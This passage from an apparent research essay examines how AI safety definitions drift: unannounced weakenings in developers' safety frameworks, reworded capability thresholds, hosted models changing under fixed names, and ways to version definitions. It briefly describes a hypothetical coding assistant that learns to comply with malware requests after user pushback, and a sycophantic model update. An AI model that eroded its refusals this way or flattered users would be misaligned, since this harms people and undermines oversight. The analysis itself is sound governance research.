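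These rates depend on how finely one divides the text. If Zhu counts whole sections and treats a section as announced when the developer announced any change in it, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The higher figures are more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a particular commitment has changed.

Longer accounts weren't much better. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its policy is more than 14,000 words long and explains in detail why the company loosened commitments that had applied regardless of what competitors did. But 58 of the 86 material changes are silent under the strict standard, and 27 are silent even under the lenient one. For example, the account does not mention that Anthropic dropped its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Across the eight pairs, the share of changes that were silent under the strict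 standard tended to be lower when the developer listed more separate items (a rank correlation of −0.58), though eight pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This share leaves out the 173 commitments that developers added, and it falls to 48% if every addition counts as a strengthening. Zhu also classed a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%. So when developers changed existing commitments, they mostly loosened them, but the figures don't show that the frameworks became weaker overall, because a new commitment may matter more or less than an existing one.

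Weakenings were also silent more often than strengthenings, at 70% against 52% under the strict standard. Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. Vaughan's account of how specialisation hides information within an organisation would explain incomplete changelogs, but not why they omit weakenings more often. The second explanation, that organisations show outsiders a formal structure that differs from what they do, would explain that difference. Zhu thinks the results fit the second better but doesn't infer intent, because the people who write changelogs may simply be keener on what they have added.

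The gap almost disappears under the lenient standard. Developers failed to mention weakenings about as often as strengthenings (33% against 30%), but were vaguer about the weakenings they did mention. The statistical test behind the strict comparison treats all the changes as independent, although many come from the same revision. Zhu warns that this overstates precision in another comparison, and the same is true here. The gap is in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs, which supports the finding, though some of those pairs contain only two or four strengthenings.

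### Changes to thresholds

Of the commitments, triggers and thresholds are the closest to definitions, because they determine which models or test results call for a safeguard. Zhu found 69 material changes to them, 60 of which were in revisions with an account of what changed. The published rates imply that developers announced 24 of the 60, partially announced 25 and did not mention 11. The lenient rate, which counts only the unmentioned changes, is 18%, the lowest of the study's nine categories of commitment. But a reader of the 25 partial announcements would learn only that something about a threshold had changed, not whether more or fewer models now crossed it.

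Developers have dropped several numerical thresholds. xAI used to accept a model for deployment only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The June 2026 version of its safety document replaces this limit with a judgment about whether each risk is acceptable with a margin of security. Anthropic used to treat a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure of the resources behind a model, as one reason for a comprehensive assessment. It replaced this trigger with risk reports every three to six months, and announced the new schedule without mentioning that it had removed the trigger.

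Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) changed the definition of one of its "critical capability levels", which concerns models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached this level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, it reaches the level if it "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially "from historical rates".

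Removing "can" matters even without the numbers. A model that could greatly speed up research, but that nobody has yet used for it, met the old definition and doesn't meet the new one. Google DeepMind sets earlier "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model is nearing a level before it gets there. If those fail, the company would recognise the level only after the acceleration had begun.

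Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had "sharpened" its definitions of the levels. Zhu counts the change as partially announced because the post mentions the definitions in general but not the lost baseline. The post also announced that the company would now review safety cases (arguments that it has reduced the risks enough) before large internal deployments of such models as well as before external launches. Reaching the threshold therefore triggers more reviews than before, though the threshold may be harder to reach.

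How much harder depends on what "historical" means. Suppose an index of AI progress rose by 10 points a year from 2020 to 2024, and that its yearly gain then grows by 20% each year. Suppose also that "substantially" still means twice as fast. The table compares each year's gain with the gain needed under three readings of the baseline:

| Year | Points gained | Needed: twice the 2020–2024 average | Needed: twice the average of all earlier years since 2020 | Needed: twice the average of the previous five years |
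|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2026 | 14.4 | 20.0 | 20.7 | 20.8 |
| 2027 | 17.3 | 20.0 | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| 2028 | 20.7 | 20.0 | 23.4 | 25.5 |
| 2029 | 24.9 | 20.0 | 25.4 | 29.8 |
| 2030 | 29.9 | 20.0 | 27.9 | 35.7 |

With the fixed baseline, progress crosses the threshold in 2028. If "historical rates" means every earlier year since 2020, it crosses in 2030. With a five-year average, it never crosses, because the average rises as progress accelerates. As long as growth continues at 20%, the yearly gain settles at about 1.67 times the average of the previous five years, even though progress doubles in speed about every four years.

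The new wording can also lower the threshold. Version 3.0 has no "2x", so a reader could take "substantially" to mean one and a half times as fast. With the five-year average, progress would then cross the threshold in 2027, a year earlier than under the old wording. A moving baseline would also fall if progress slowed. In the old version, "2x" was only an example, and the comparison with 2020–2024 depended on the quality of the measurements from those years. The rewording certainly left more of the threshold to the judgment of whoever applies it.

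Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps version 3.0's wording for this threshold. It adds a glossary that doesn't define "historical rates" and a changelog that lists six items for version 3.1 but still only a date for version 3.0. The history now includes another year of progress, so on either of the moving readings the threshold has changed, although a redline between the two versions would show no change to it. The 2025 edit was not drift, because it was a decision, but the movement since then may well be, because it needs no further decision.

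### Files that changed under the same label

IMDA kept the label "Version 1.5" on a framework it had updated, and Zhu found nine files that AI developers had likewise replaced without a new version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as the spelling of a contributor's surname or a missing line in a table of contents.

Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a document that was also labelled version 1.1 but differed in two material ways. The original covered models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the replacement dropped "match or". A new model exactly as capable as the current leader was therefore covered by the original but not by the replacement. Meta also changed "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario" in its condition for withholding a model.

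The same file contains an edit that Zhu classed as not material, but it changed what a definition covers. Meta had defined when a catastrophic outcome counts as "net new" with a list introduced by "i.e.", which made the list complete. The edit changed "i.e." to "e.g.", so the items are only examples and other things can qualify.

The changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to the company's main policy, describes four versions, but the first three were no longer on the company's portal when Zhu looked for them. In the June 2026 entry, Anthropic wrote that it had revised a threshold for automated research partly to "clarify how the threshold is operationalized". Without the earlier text, outsiders can't check whether this clarification left the threshold where it was or moved it a long way.

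### What a redline adds

Zhu also traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to version 3.1 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. This pair is separate from the twelve in the main results. Of 61 commitments, 56 stayed the same, four became weaker and one was new. The redline marks 15 passages, of which six are editorial and the other nine produce the five material changes.

Anthropic had also published two prose accounts of this revision. A person who read only those would have missed one change and learned of another but not its direction. When Anthropic decides whether a risk report must cover an internal model, it compares that model with others, and the missed change concerned which models it uses for that comparison. This is very close to a change in a definition, because it affects which models fall under the rule.

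For two of the five changes, though, Anthropic did not state in the redline or any other publication whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. Redlines are also least helpful for the largest revisions. Anthropic published none for its move to version 3.0, and a redline of such a thorough rewrite might have marked nearly every line.

### Duties to explain a revision

Two sets of rules cover these revisions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires its signatories to assess their frameworks at least once a year and to record in a changelog how and why each one changed. Signatories must also send each update to the EU's AI Office within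 five business days.

Zhu argues that a developer can meet both duties with a general description. A justification gives the reason for a revision, and one reason can cover 40 changes without identifying any. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions published before the Californian law took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions by different companies can't show what effect the law had, but they provide no sign that it helped.

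The proposed remedy is an "enumeration duty", which would require a developer to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy this automatically, but the redlined revision shows that a redline doesn't give the direction of a change. Adding a short list would come closer. Zhu also expects that some companies might comply in form only, by marking every edit without flagging the important ones.

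The duty would help somewhat with definitions. Google DeepMind would have had to disclose that it had removed a dated baseline from a threshold, and readers could have asked why. But someone must still decide which changes are material, and one careful coder has already left out the switch from "i.e." to "e.g.". Because the duty applies only to edits, it would also have produced an entry for "historical rates" in 2025 but none in any later year, however far the baseline moved.

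### How far to trust the count

Zhu was the only person who checked the classifications by hand. A Claude model made the first pass under a written codebook, and further runs of Claude models were used to test whether the results were repeatable. Zhu, who had written the codebook and knew the hypothesis, settled the disputes. Two other Claude models then classified a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Agreement on whether a change was material was higher, at 0.94 or above.

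Zhu re-examined 249 commitments on which the runs had disagreed, and then had them classified again without the earlier answers. Over these two steps, the strict rate fell from 67% to 64% and the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The finding that developers fully identify only about a third of their changes is therefore fairly stable, but the share of changes that a reader would miss completely depends heavily on how one interprets "partially announced".

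Zhu added that category only after the first pass, much as the practitioners who tested EvalGen revised their criteria after seeing some outputs. Unlike them, Zhu documented the change by freezing the revised codebook under a new version number and releasing the earlier classifications with the final ones, so outsiders can see that the lenient rate moved by 23 points.

The codebook excludes sentences that define terms, which is a more basic limit for studying drift. A change to a definition is counted only if it also appears in a commitment, as it does when the definition is itself a threshold. The 64% is therefore not an estimate of how often developers change definitions silently. Zhu also has no comparable figure for other kinds of regulated document, so the study cannot show whether AI developers are unusually bad at reporting their revisions.

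The collection also leaves out documents about how models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Their terms often affect a deployed agent more directly than a capability threshold does, because the model itself may have to apply them. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec is still available separately, so a researcher could trace each of its rules to a later edition and compare the changes with OpenAI's account of them.

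### How "safety" has widened

All these documents also depend on the broader term "safety", which has no version number. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safety" has come to cover much more in discussions of AI than it does in engineering. They borrow the idea of "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who distinguishes two directions. A concept creeps *vertically* when it takes in milder cases, as "bullying" did when people stopped requiring that the behaviour be repeated. It creeps *horizontally* when it takes in new kinds of case, such as bullying online or among adults at work.

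Fearnley and Habli start from a definition used in safety science, the discipline behind standards for cars and industrial equipment. A system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health here means mainly injury, death and severe psychological damage. They find vertical creep in work that treats a chatbot's effect on its users' mood and emotional wellbeing as a matter of safety. They find horizontal creep where safety is extended to existential risk from future AI systems and to systemic injustice. As an example of the latter, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) counted biased outputs and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety.

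Existential risk is the more debatable example, because human extinction obviously harms human health. Fearnley and Habli answer that the worry goes beyond physical harm to include the loss of people's autonomy and of their ability to create value and meaning. Some of the writing they cite does express this broader worry, but a rule against AI systems that might kill everyone would fit the engineering definition as it stands.

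Zhu traces commitments by comparing two dated texts from the same company, so the wording before and after each change is known. Fearnley and Habli instead compare a definition from one field with selected statements from another. They don't count uses of the word "safety" or follow any one group over time, so they can't show how fast its meaning changed or how common the wider use is. Some of the contrast may not be change, because engineers and AI researchers could have meant different things by the word from the beginning. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that their idea of creep includes differences between safety in general and AI safety in particular, as well as change over time.

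They think the concept of safety has widened because AI systems cause harms that older machines couldn't. They see benefits in this, because a company that considers more kinds of harm may notice how they interact, and has to specify which ones its safety case addresses. The drawbacks include disputes over what the field is for and the risk that "safety" becomes too broad a term to use. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the declaration from the UK's 2023 AI summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

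A term can come to cover more while commitments loosen, as happened in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. The revision added a capability level for harmful manipulation and removed the dated baseline from the research threshold. Flynn and colleagues gave the new level its own section in their post but covered the definitions in one sentence. Because the framework now addressed more kinds of danger, a reader of the post could easily have concluded that it had become stricter throughout.

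## Observations of hosted models that apply definitions

A definition can produce different verdicts when a different model applies it, even if nobody has edited the definition. A company that runs its own grader decides when to change the model. Many companies instead send each case to a model hosted by another firm, and that firm can change the model without changing the model's name.

### What a model's name refers to

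Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, use the term *referential stability* for a property that such names often lack. An *identifier* is a name, such as "gpt-4o", that refers to a *configuration*. The configuration includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the host's instructions, filters, settings, software and hardware. The *resolution* is whatever connects the identifier to the configuration, in this case the host's servers. The *context* is the range of times, places and users for which someone wants to rely on the name.

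If $r(i;c)$ is the configuration that identifier $i$ leads to on occasion $c$, the identifier is stable over a context $C$ when a single configuration $s$ satisfies

$$r(i;c) = s \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

A hosted model's name often works like a Git branch name, which refers to whatever a programmer added last. But the people who cite the name in an audit treat it like a commit hash, which always refers to the same saved state.

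Suppose an auditor reports in March that a hosted grader catches 95% of irreversible actions. Anyone who relies on the report in June assumes that the March configuration caught 95% and that the grader's name still refers to that configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis call the auditor's claim *bound* if the name is stable throughout the context in which people use it, and *unbound* otherwise. An unbound claim can be true of the system the auditor tested, but a customer in June can't find out whether they are using that system.

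In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. The model kept its name throughout, so people who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

### Six names and their system fingerprints

OpenAI returns a short string called a "system fingerprint" with each response from one of its older interfaces. It says the string identifies the configuration behind the response, and advises developers to treat a new string as a sign that something has changed. If the string changed only when the configuration did, it could serve as a version label for the model that applies a definition.

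Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026, using one account and the same settings. They collected 69,600 system fingerprints, 11,600 per name. Four of the names include a date, which is supposed to fix the model version.

| Model name | Share of responses with the commonest system fingerprint | Distinct system fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
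| gpt-4o, dated 13 May 2024 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o, dated 20 November 2024 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o, undated | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o, dated 6 August 2024 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1, dated 14 April 2025 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1, undated | 7.2% | 223 |

Even for the most stable model name, two randomly chosen responses would have the same system fingerprint less than a fifth of the time, so the fingerprint can't serve as a version label. OpenAI has since marked it as deprecated, and the company's newer interface doesn't return it.

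The survey does not show that any model applied a definition differently. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the string covers, and the string may change when a request goes to a different machine or when engineers update the serving software. Ristea and Mavroudis compared the strings, not the models' answers, so they can't tell whether the weights changed. They define a name as unstable when it leads to "materially different" configurations, but a changed string doesn't establish that the difference was material.

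The name "gpt-4o" shared 121 strings with the August 2024 version, which the undated name points to according to OpenAI's documentation. The May and November versions shared none with any other name. The string therefore probably depends partly on the model, but a customer who sees a new string still can't tell which part of the configuration changed.

### Perspective's changing verdicts on toxicity

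Researchers have compared the verdicts of Perspective, a free service that scores how toxic text is from 0 to 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. It retrained the model behind the service several times without changing the name or letting users choose an earlier version.

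In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective in February 2023 to rescore about 99,000 text fragments that it had scored by September 2020. The number of fragments scoring above 0.5, which they counted as toxic, fell from 21,744 to 11,676. This is a fall of 46%, though they report 49%. About 10,000 fragments went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

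Some of these changes were clearly corrections. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 in 2020 to 0.02 in 2023, and the score for the start of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Several fragments with unusually spelled swear words went from low scores to high ones. These are the most extreme cases, so they don't show how many of the other 10,000 were corrections.

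The 46% probably also overstates how much Perspective's standard moved on ordinary text. The dataset's sentences were chosen by their old scores, with 25,000 from each quarter of the range. High scores are rare in ordinary writing, so this method picks up many sentences that the old model scored too high by mistake. A new model that made different mistakes would lower many of those scores even if it was no more lenient overall.

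HELM, a public benchmark that had used Perspective to rank 37 language models by the toxicity of their outputs, provides a fairer test. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs in April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old. The measured share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, mostly by small amounts, which changed the rank of 24 models. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

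Small changes matter more when researchers compare new scores with old ones. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had a published worst-case toxicity of 33.2%. A few months later, the same outputs scored 23.6% on Perspective. A rival method that scored 28% on the newer version would seem to beat UDDIA's published result, despite doing worse than UDDIA on that version. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the drop. Jigsaw posted some updates to an online group but warned users that it couldn't announce them all.

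This is semantic drift for the researchers who relied on the scores, since they neither chose the change nor had a record of it. Perspective also applied its definition loosely from the start. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the people who labelled its training data could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, although the published definition also required that the comment be likely to drive people away. That mismatch isn't drift, but because of it users couldn't reliably tell from the definition which version of the model was right.

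### What the end of Perspective would mean

Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped handling requests for new access in February.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. After the closure, nobody will be able to check those scores by running the texts again. Benchmarks that depend on Perspective also won't be able to add new models, because they can't score the new outputs by the same standard as the old ones. Researchers already can't rerun texts on the 2020 version, because only the current one is available.

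Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets to preserve what they can. Anyone who builds a replacement can run it on the same texts and see where the two disagree. The archive can't show how Perspective would have scored other texts. It also contains identifiers instead of the texts themselves, and some of the texts may since have disappeared from their original platforms.

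Moving to another hosted service could recreate the problem. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, uses the name "omni-moderation-latest", and the model behind that name may change. Hartmann and colleagues recommend models with published weights and clear version numbers, because a user can keep a copy and run it for as long as necessary. A saved copy doesn't learn new slurs, so its user eventually has to choose between an outdated model and a new one. But the user makes that choice and can run both on the same texts first.

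### Models that keep learning in use

Today's hosted models mostly change in steps. A developer trains a model, freezes its weights, tests it and releases it, and the weights stay the same until the next release. With *continual learning*, the weights would change as people used the model. This differs from a chatbot that looks up notes on earlier conversations, because a user can delete a note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one learned habit from a model's weights.

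The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which learns from whether users accept its answers. CodeBot initially refuses to write malware. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. CodeBot learns that people who push back are usually satisfied when it gives in, so over thousands of conversations it refuses less, although nobody has attacked it or edited its rules. It might still recognise these as requests for malware and comply anyway. The change would be drift in the term "malware" only if CodeBot had stopped counting what users asked for as malware.

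A model that continually updates its weights has no natural boundary between versions. If CodeBot held 100,000 conversations a day and updated itself after every 1,000, it would pass through 100 sets of weights a day. A safety test that took a week would end about 700 updates after it began. The developer could save and test a copy, which would be a version in the full sense because it would never change. But by the time the results came in, users would be talking to a model with different weights.

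The Initiative suggests requiring a new evaluation if a deployed model moves more than a set distance from the version that evaluators tested. Comparing the model only with the previous week's version could miss gradual change, as in the example of the shrinking approval list. Regulators could also require a log of what the model learned, or require developers to keep the parts that implement safety behaviour separate from the parts that learn. None of these ideas is fully developed, and the Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the most advanced models.

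### Proof from the hardware

*Hardware attestation* is one way to make a hosted model's name reliable. The host runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that the host's staff can't alter unnoticed. When the model starts, the host commits to its weights and software, and the hardware issues a signed report that identifies them, as a hash identifies a text. The system then signs each answer with a key tied to that report. A customer can check, without seeing the weights, that an answer came from the configuration an auditor tested.

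Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how much sealing slowed a small Llama model on a single graphics processor. With 64 requests at once, the sealed version produced about 3% less text per second and took 16% longer to begin each answer. The slowdown might differ for a much larger model spread over many processors.

Cai and colleagues note that attestation moves trust from the host to the hardware's manufacturer. Customers must still trust the host to some extent, because Ristea and Mavroudis assume that it sets up the system correctly and doesn't control every part of the attestation process. The host must also agree to take part, and customers need a trustworthy record of what the attestation report should contain. A filter that runs outside the sealed area could change without affecting that report.

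### Evidence from the model's answers

*Behavioural fingerprinting* needs no help from the host. Here the fingerprint is a sample of the model's answers, unlike the string that OpenAI supplies. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, take one by sending 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and turning each answer into an embedding. They take another every few hours and measure how far the answers have moved. For each prompt, the distance is

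$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are answers from the first sample and $Y$ and $Y'$ are answers from the later one. The first term measures how much answers differ between the samples, and the other two subtract how much they differ within each sample anyway. The program adds up the distances for all the prompts, then shuffles the answers between the samples many times. If shuffling rarely produces a total as large as the real one, the model has probably changed. It declares a change once enough evidence has built up over successive samples.

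In tests on self-hosted models, the method immediately detected a switch to another model, a newer version, different serving software or a compressed copy. It needed 18 samples to detect a slight change in a setting that controls randomness. In December 2025, it flagged a change at Parasail, a commercial host, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it was not evidence that the model itself had changed.

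Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use far fewer requests in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words, because even a tiny change in the weights can then change which word it favours. They watched 53 hosted models for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the changelog of the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model. A company that used the old name for its grader would have had its definitions applied by a different model from that day, and would have known only if it read the changelog or ran a test like this. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per model.

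Fingerprinting is weaker against a host that wants to hide a change. Cai and colleagues tested a related method on a compressed copy of a large Llama model. When the compressed copy answered only a fifth of requests, the method detected it no more often than chance. A host could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the original model. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore propose publishing some prompts so that others can repeat the check, and keeping another set secret and changing it over time.

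| | Hardware attestation | Behavioural fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|
| What it can establish | The weights and software named in the report are the same as before | Answers to the test prompts have probably changed, or show no detectable change |
| Whom a customer must trust | The hardware manufacturer, and the host to set the system up properly | Whoever runs the test, and the host not to give the test prompts special treatment |
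| Whether the host must cooperate | Yes | No |

Attestation suits a regulator who can require cooperation and has to allow for deception, while fingerprinting suits a researcher who wants to know whether a replication may have failed because the model changed. Neither method shows how a model applies a particular definition. A change that affects none of the grader's verdicts may still produce a new attestation report or trigger a fingerprint alarm, so a company that gets either one still has to rerun its own reference cases through the grader.

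## Versioning the text of a definition

By rerunning its reference cases, a company can tell whether its grader's verdicts have changed. To decide how to respond, it also has to know which text the grader was supposed to apply. That can be hard to work out after a few months if several people edit the definition of "irreversible" in a shared document and nobody saves the old wording.

### A record for one definition

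Suppose the company writes down its definition of "irreversible" and gives it a record like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | DEF-17, currently named "irreversible" |
| Version | 1.0.0 |
| Text | An action is irreversible if the company can't restore what it changed. |
| Depends on | DEF-9, "restore", version 1.0.0 |
| In force | From 09:00 UTC on 12 January 2026 |
| Owner | Head of operations |
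| Replaces | Nothing |

The identifier is an arbitrary code, so the company can rename the term without losing its history. The identifier stays the same through every revision, and the version number identifies a particular revision of the text. ENERO Foundry, which sets rules for a family of published ontologies, similarly requires an ontology's identifier to stay the same across versions and each version to have a number, a publication date and a list of changes.

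Ristea and Mavroudis distinguish references that are stable by construction from those that are stable by convention. A Git commit hash is stable by construction because Git computes it from the content. A Git tag, which marks a release, is stable only by convention because a programmer can move or delete it, even though it is meant to stay fixed. A DOI, the permanent identifier of a scholarly article, is also stable by convention because it depends on social and contractual commitments. The same is true of "DEF-17, version 1.0.0", so the record should also include a content hash.

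The company also needs a rule against editing a version in place. Under SDMX, a standard for exchanging statistical data, anything published with an ordinary three-part number such as 1.0.0 cannot be changed. A revision needs a higher number, and unfinished work carries the suffix "-draft". IMDA and Meta both updated frameworks without changing the version number, which this rule would have prohibited.

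The date in force determines which version applies to an action. It includes a time because an agent may take thousands of actions on the day of a change. The owner is the person who approves revisions and settles unclear cases. The last field links each version to the one it replaced, so an auditor can compare the current definition with both the previous version and the original.

### When one definition depends on another

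The record says that "irreversible" depends on "restore", which in turn depends on a third definition:

- **Irreversible:** An action is irreversible if the company can't restore what it changed.
- **Restore:** To restore something is to return it to its exact previous state at a reasonable cost.
- **Reasonable cost:** A cost is reasonable if it is no more than $500.

Deleting a database that would cost $2,000 to rebuild is irreversible under these definitions. In June, the finance team raises the limit for a reasonable cost to $5,000 because it is tired of approving small repairs. The deletion now counts as reversible, so the agent stops asking for approval. Nobody has edited the definition of "irreversible", so a hash of its text is the same as in January.

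The solution is to compute each definition's hash from its text together with the hashes of the definitions it uses:

$$h(d) = H\big(\text{text of } d,\ h(d_1), \dots, h(d_k)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $d_1, \dots, d_k$ are the definitions that $d$ refers to directly. The company starts with "reasonable cost", which refers to none of the others. It adds the resulting hash to the text of "restore" and hashes the two together, then does the same for "irreversible". After the finance team's edit, the two kinds of hash give different results:

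| Definition | Edited? | Hash of the text alone | Hash with dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable cost | Yes | Changes | Changes |
| Restore | No | Stays the same | Changes |
| Irreversible | No | Stays the same | Changes |

The programming language Unison identifies code in this way. Unison's *The big idea* explains that the hash of a function covers its parsed code, with the names of other functions replaced by their hashes. Unison stores human-readable names separately, as pointers that a programmer can redirect. The content behind a hash never changes, so editing a function creates a second one. All code that used the old function keeps using it until a programmer switches it over, and Unison maintains a list of what is left to switch.

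If the company's definitions worked like this, the finance team could immediately adopt the $5,000 limit for its own work. The definitions of "restore" and "irreversible" would still use the $500 limit until their owners chose to change it. Two definitions of "reasonable cost" would exist side by side, much as Unison allows two versions of an "Email" type in the same program.

A company can get some of the same protection from a *lockfile*, which lists the exact version of every dependency. It should also keep copies of the definitions it borrows, because nobody can recover a lost text from its hash. Ristea and Mavroudis mention the 2016 removal of the left-pad package from a public registry, which broke thousands of programs that relied on it. A rule that borrows its definition of "serious incident" from a regulator's web page could fail in the same way.

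Dependency hashing works in practice for code. Unison has reached version 1.0, and its makers use it to run their own cloud service. There doesn't seem to be a published trial with safety definitions, which are harder because they are in ordinary language. Unison can find a function's dependencies by parsing it, but a person has to list those of an English sentence and may miss some. For example, "exact previous state" depends on whether a database's state includes the time of each entry's last edit. Renaming a variable doesn't affect a Unison hash, but correcting a comma in the definition of "reasonable cost" would change all three hashes in the example.

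Another problem is that circular definitions can't be hashed separately. If "irreversible" means "impossible to restore" and "restore" means "reverse a change", neither hash can be computed without the other. The company would have to hash the two texts as a single unit or, better, rewrite one of them.

Some definitions also depend on things outside their text. A threshold in Google DeepMind's framework refers to "historical rates", and the baseline for those rates moves over time. A hash of the framework would change when the baseline does only if the threshold named a dated dataset and the hash covered that dataset too.

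### Version numbers and retired terms

A dependency hash changes just as much for a corrected comma as for a tenfold rise in a cost limit. Programmers often use *semantic versioning* to mark which changes matter. In version 2.3.1, a developer raises the 2 (the major number) for a change that may break other people's programs, the 3 (the minor number) for a compatible addition, and the 1 (the patch number) for a small fix.

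Some publishers of ontologies (machine-readable lists of concepts and the relations between them) use the same system. The *eProcurement Ontology Versioning Rules* from TED, the EU's online journal of public contracts, require a new major version for deleting a concept or changing its web address, and a new minor version for adding a concept. Any other change is a patch, including a change to a definition.

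This makes sense for TED, because programmers use the version numbers to check whether their queries will still work, and a query that finds a concept by its address will run even if the definition's wording changes. A safety team cares more about what the definition means. Under TED's rules, raising the limit for a reasonable cost from $500 to $5,000 would be a patch, even though actions that cost between $500 and $5,000 to undo would no longer need approval.

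The Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard language for writing ontologies, comes closer to what a safety team needs. An OWL ontology can have one address for the whole series and another for each version. Its publisher can also record which version it replaces and whether the two are compatible. In the original OWL standard, declaring a version backward compatible means that every identifier keeps its intended interpretation, which is nearly the same as saying that no definition has drifted. But this is only the publisher's claim, and OWL programs don't test it.

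Jonquet and Poveda-Villalon (2023), in *About versioning ontologies or any digital objects with clear semantics*, describe how to put version information into metadata that programs can read. The metadata should also record the reason for a revision. Klein and Fensel, in *Ontology versioning on the Semantic Web*, give three reasons why ontologies change: the domain itself changes, people adapt the ontology to another task, or they come to think about the domain differently. The company's cost limit is an example of the second, since finance changed it for repairs and affected the agent by accident.

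By convention, ontology publishers also keep the identifiers of terms they retire. The Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes do, marks such terms as obsolete. If the company retired DEF-9 and later reused that code for "customer data", anyone who looked up DEF-9 from an old log entry would find the wrong definition.

### A proposed rule for major changes

A safety team could number its versions by their effect on verdicts. The rule below is a proposal, not an existing convention:

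- A change is **major** if any case with a settled verdict gets a different one.
- It is **minor** if no settled verdict changes but the new text settles a case that the old text left open.
- It is a **patch** if it does neither.

The proposal and TED's rules give quite different numbers to the same edits:

| Edit | Under TED's rules | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit for a reasonable cost from $500 to $5,000 | Patch | Major |
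| State that an email with an unsend button is irreversible, where careful readers had disagreed | Patch | Minor |
| Correct a spelling mistake | Patch | Patch |
| Add a new concept that no rule uses yet | Minor | Patch |

The proposal also applies to definitions that nobody has edited. Once the $5,000 limit is applied to "irreversible", the definition needs a new major version because the verdict on the $2,000 database has changed. Google DeepMind's removal of "can" from its research threshold would also be a major change.

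Nobody can check every possible case, so the company would compare verdicts on its reference cases. If none of those costs between $500 and $5,000 to undo, the finance team's edit would pass as a patch. As a safeguard, someone other than the editor could look for a case whose verdict would change, but "patch" would still mean only that nobody had found one.

The rule may also be too sensitive, because a single obscure case is enough to require a major version. If most revisions are major, people may stop paying attention to the number. A short description of the affected cases would help, such as "2.0.0: actions that cost $500 to $5,000 to undo no longer need approval". It shows the direction of the change, which neither a version number nor a redline does.

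### The definition in force at the time

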